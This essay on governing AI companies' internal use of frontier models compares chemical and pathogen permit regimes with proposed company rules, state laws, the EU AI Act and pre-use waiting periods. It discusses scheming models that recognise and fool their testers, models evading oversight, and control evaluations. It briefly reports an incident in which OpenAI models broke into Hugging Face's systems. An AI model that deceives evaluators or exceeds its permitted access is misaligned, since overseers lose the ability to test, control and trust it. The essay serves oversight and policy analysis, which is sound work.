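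Under both sets of EPA rules, the firm first judges for itself whether it is exempt. A pesticide developer who is unsure can ask EPA for a ruling, and a chemical firm should be ready to justify its claim to an exemption if EPA asks. This saves a lot of paperwork, but EPA may never learn that a firm is relying on an exemption. That is tolerable for a few grams of a chemical in a flask. The rule for living pesticides is a better model for AI systems that can act outside the company or help to build their successors. Under such a rule, the company would notify the regulator before it started, and the regulator would decide whether to require a permit.

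## What the report asks of AI companies and what has been adopted since

Stix and colleagues recommend measures that a company could start on its own, and they link each one to a rule from their three main case studies. Although most of the precedents are permits, they do not ask any government to license internal AI.

| What the precedents require | What an AI company would do |
|---|---|
| Applicants assess risks and report earlier tests before the work starts | Test each new system for scheming and other dangers before staff use it |
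| A firm that test-markets a chemical declares how many people will receive it | Write an internal usage policy that says who may use the system, and for what |
| Applicants give their safety data to an agency | Share test results and other key documents with selected staff and officials ("targeted transparency") |
| A pathogen laboratory plans for theft, leaks and fires | Draw up a disaster resilience plan with the government |

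The tests belong in the company's frontier safety policy, the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2025 companies used these policies mainly to decide what to release. OpenAI's policy already covered important AI agents that the company used only in-house, and the report recommended that every company's policy cover internal use explicitly.

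Test marketing rules cap the number of people, whereas the proposed usage policy sorts them into tiers of access. Cleared security researchers might get full access, for example, and the sales team little or none. This is closer to the individual approval that staff at pathogen laboratories need. The policy could also limit how much critical code a system writes by itself, or require two people to approve an action. This second idea comes partly from the handling of nuclear weapons.

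The resilience plan differs from a laboratory's incident plan in that a government agency would ideally hold it and its trigger is more precise. Before using a system, the company would write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Anything that undermines a claim in the safety case would count as an incident. If one claim is that the model cannot reach the internet, a single outside connection would trigger the plan, even if it did no harm.

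### One research model, six steps

Suppose a company has trained a model that can design and run AI experiments, and wants it to help build the next model. The report proposes two bodies to handle this. The Internal Deployment Team consists of technical and governance staff. The Internal Deployment Overseeing Board is a more senior, independent group, preferably of outside experts. The model would go through six steps:

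1. **Testing.** The Team tests the model, with help from outside specialists. If a result crosses a tripwire, the Team applies the precautions to which the company has already committed.
2. **Reporting.** The Team sends the Board a report on the tests and a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the safety work on it. The Board decides whether it has seen enough, and can ask for more tests.
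3. **Approval.** The Board decides whether the company may use the model at all. If so, it writes the usage policy. It might let one research group run experiments with the model but bar the model from editing its own monitoring software.
4. **Access.** The Team switches the model on for the approved users and enforces the limits.
5. **Disclosure.** The Board decides what to tell staff and government agencies.
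6. **Supervision.** The Team keeps testing the model, and the Board checks that staff follow the policy. The Board could review usage daily and audit who has access.

The third step looks much like a permit, except that the Board gets its power from the company. Stix and colleagues admit that this may not be enough if somebody can overrule or disband the Board, and cite OpenAI's previous board as a warning. They also suggest that government officials could sit on the Board once systems threaten national security. The third step would then effectively be a state permit.

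The Board would also write the usage policy and judge how well it was working. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four separate responsibilities under the EU's code for general-purpose AI: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Board and the Team cover the first three fairly well. The report doesn't clearly assign anyone to assurance, which means checking that the whole arrangement works. A footnote suggests that outside experts or resident inspectors could review the records, and this should have been one of the six steps.

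### Company rule or state permit

The report asks a company to test a system to find out whether it has reached a tripwire, and to get the Board's approval whatever the tests show. Only the extra precautions depend on the tripwire. The report therefore understates what it asks for when it describes its proposals as "company-led" and built around tripwires, so that a company need do nothing until it reaches one.

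The bigger difference from the precedents is enforcement. A laboratory that loses its registration must stop work, whereas an AI company that ignores a voluntary policy has only broken a promise, and outsiders may never find out.

Stix and colleagues give three reasons for leaving the rules to companies. They say the choice reflects the report's limited scope and is "not a commentary on optimal future intervention points". They also want companies to keep innovating and to take precautions only when signs of danger appear. Finally, they expect that governments may need to step in later. Meanwhile, a government could offer companies energy or better security in return for information about their internal systems.

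The report's limited scope is a fair reason not to draft a law, but it leaves a gap in the argument. The precedents support what the report asks companies to do, such as testing first and planning for accidents. However, in nearly every case an agency can refuse approval, so the precedents don't support trusting companies to enforce these measures themselves.

Mandatory rules can still be flexible. Pathogen laboratories, for example, write their own security and biosafety plans, and the government decides whether the plans are good enough. Flexibility was a better reason for keeping rules voluntary in 2025 than it is now, because tests for scheming were new then and a law requiring a particular test would soon have been out of date.

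The offer of energy and security would appeal mainly to companies that want to work with the government, but a group planning to use AI to seize power would have strong reason to refuse it.

### What the law requires now

California and New York have since passed laws that mention internal use, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers it. None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before using its AI internally.

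| Rule | Notice | Assessment | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Quarterly summaries and incident reports | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | The same, plus registration of the company | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, if it covers internal use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | No |
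| US pathogen rules, for comparison | A full application | Yes | Yes, before a laboratory may hold the agent |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must review their assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary every three months. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines "extensively", and that the state gets summaries without the underlying test data or any independent way to check them. The nearest precedent is the research exemption for chemicals, under which the EPA receives no summary.

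New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law. It gives companies only 72 hours to report most incidents, but lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. A large developer must also register with the state before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew every two years. The registration identifies the company but not its internal models, whereas a pathogen certificate lists each agent.

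A federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further and ban companies from deploying a model unless they complied with a government testing programme. But it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model kept in-house.

### Pistillo on the EU AI Act

The European question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

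Pistillo had already taken up the question by himself in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum that Apollo published in December 2025. He revised it in May 2026 as a chapter for a legal commentary. He argues that the Act probably covers most internal use. It applies to companies "putting into service" an AI system, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. A general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Even a model that runs in America could fall under the Act if the company shares the model's research output with staff in Europe.

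This reading is plausible, but a sentence in Recital 97 of the Act's preamble is a problem for it. The sentence says that the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes it in a footnote, and he can't easily dismiss it as mere preamble because his own argument about models relies on the same recital. A company could say that a model used only for research is not essential to any product. A regulator could reply that the research produces the company's next product. That seems right when a model is helping to build a successor that the company means to sell, but it is less clear for a line of models that never leaves the company.

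Article 2(6) of the Act, which is binding, also exempts systems developed and used solely for "scientific research and development". Pistillo treats this as the main exception in his memorandum. The exemption also appears in a recital, and the 2025 report's appendix dismissed it because recitals are not binding.

To define scientific research, Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH separates scientific research, which uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, from research aimed at developing a product or process. Pistillo takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training a small model to have a hidden flaw, so that researchers can study it, would pass both. Using AI to make better use of the company's chips would fail the purpose test, since the aim is a better product.

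Pistillo sees difficulties with both the scale and purpose tests. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. Purpose is hard to determine because a general discovery may end up in a future model. Still, the comparison is more useful than the report's use of test marketing, because it covers research inside the company and whether conditions are controlled.

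Pistillo calls the EU AI Act's coverage of internal use an open question, which is the safer description, but his conclusion also describes a "clear-cut rule" that internal use triggers the Act. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, has the same inconsistency.

Even if Pistillo is right, the Act would not require a permit. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice promise to use a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they make that judgment themselves. Kwon and Casper add that the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. Regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's safety process for a model they treat as purely internal.

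### Waiting before internal use

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) warns against delaying a model's release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Two proposals from November 2026 would make companies wait before they use a new model themselves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies, and would limit AI that improves itself. One limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for AI research. Amodei calls this wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version.

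In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of a wait. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue with the previous model, which is nearly as good. They conclude that the plan would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. But a wait that barely slows progress could still be worthwhile if testers catch a scheming model before it starts work on its successor.

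Unlike a permit requirement, a waiting period alone does not stop a company from using a model on day 61 if testers find a serious problem on day 30. Test marketing also has a fixed period, but EPA uses those 45 days to decide whether to approve it. Amodei would also give the government power to block risky training. Adding a power to block risky internal use at the end of the wait would bring the plan closer to the precedents.

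In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a waiting period during which a company could use a new model internally only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The company would first send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

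In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If so, domestic permits would not be enough either.

### Models that keep changing

A permit normally covers something fixed, such as a named pathogen or a particular aircraft. Kwon and Casper imagine an AI system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting. The company may also have split it into several versions. The system may have no clear first day of use, because staff can gradually come to rely on what began as an experiment.

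Stix and colleagues partly anticipate this. The Board they propose would get regular updates on systems that the company uses for a long time and keeps changing. The EU's code requires a new assessment when a company has reason to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. The code's example of such a change is access to more tools. Under both the code and the state laws, however, the company decides which changes matter.

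Wang's fingerprint would let an auditor check that the model in use is the one the company tested. Any retraining changes the fingerprint, so a company would have to use fixed versions internally, much as it does with customers. That seems a reasonable burden for a 10-day wait but a heavy one for 90 days. Wang also considers counting the wait from an earlier version that is similar enough, but then somebody would have to decide how similar is enough.

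The fingerprint covers only the weights, so it stays the same if the company gives the model a new password or connects it to the internet. These changes need a separate rule, like the one for when reactor operators must get approval for a modification. The company should also compare the system with the last version it assessed, rather than with the previous day's, so that small changes are counted together, as small pesticide trials are under the 10-acre limit.

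### Models that know they are being tested

Stix and colleagues accept that a scheming system could undermine every other safety assessment by fooling its testers. Joey KL says in *Joey KL's Shortform* that the newest models have become much better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

One reply is to test the safeguards instead of the model's intentions. The report recommends "control evaluations" and expects that companies will eventually need to assume a scheming system has passed the earlier tests, then check whether their safeguards would still stop it. This is the most promising answer because it does not depend on the system behaving honestly, although testers still have to think of the tricks the system might try.

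Researchers can also try to make a model act as though nobody were testing it. Pistillo cites work by Tim Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to recognise evaluations and then altered its internal activity so that it behaved as it would in real use. The method may work less well on a model that learned to recognise evaluations by itself.

Joey KL suggests gradual deployment, so that a company learns from real use, much as manufacturers do with experimental aircraft. Unlike an aircraft, however, a scheming system might behave well until it had enough access to do something important. Using the system for minor tasks can reveal ordinary faults, but a good record on them is much weaker evidence of what it would do with control over its successor's training. Before granting that kind of access, the company should ask what a scheming system could do with it and whether anyone could stop it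 in time.
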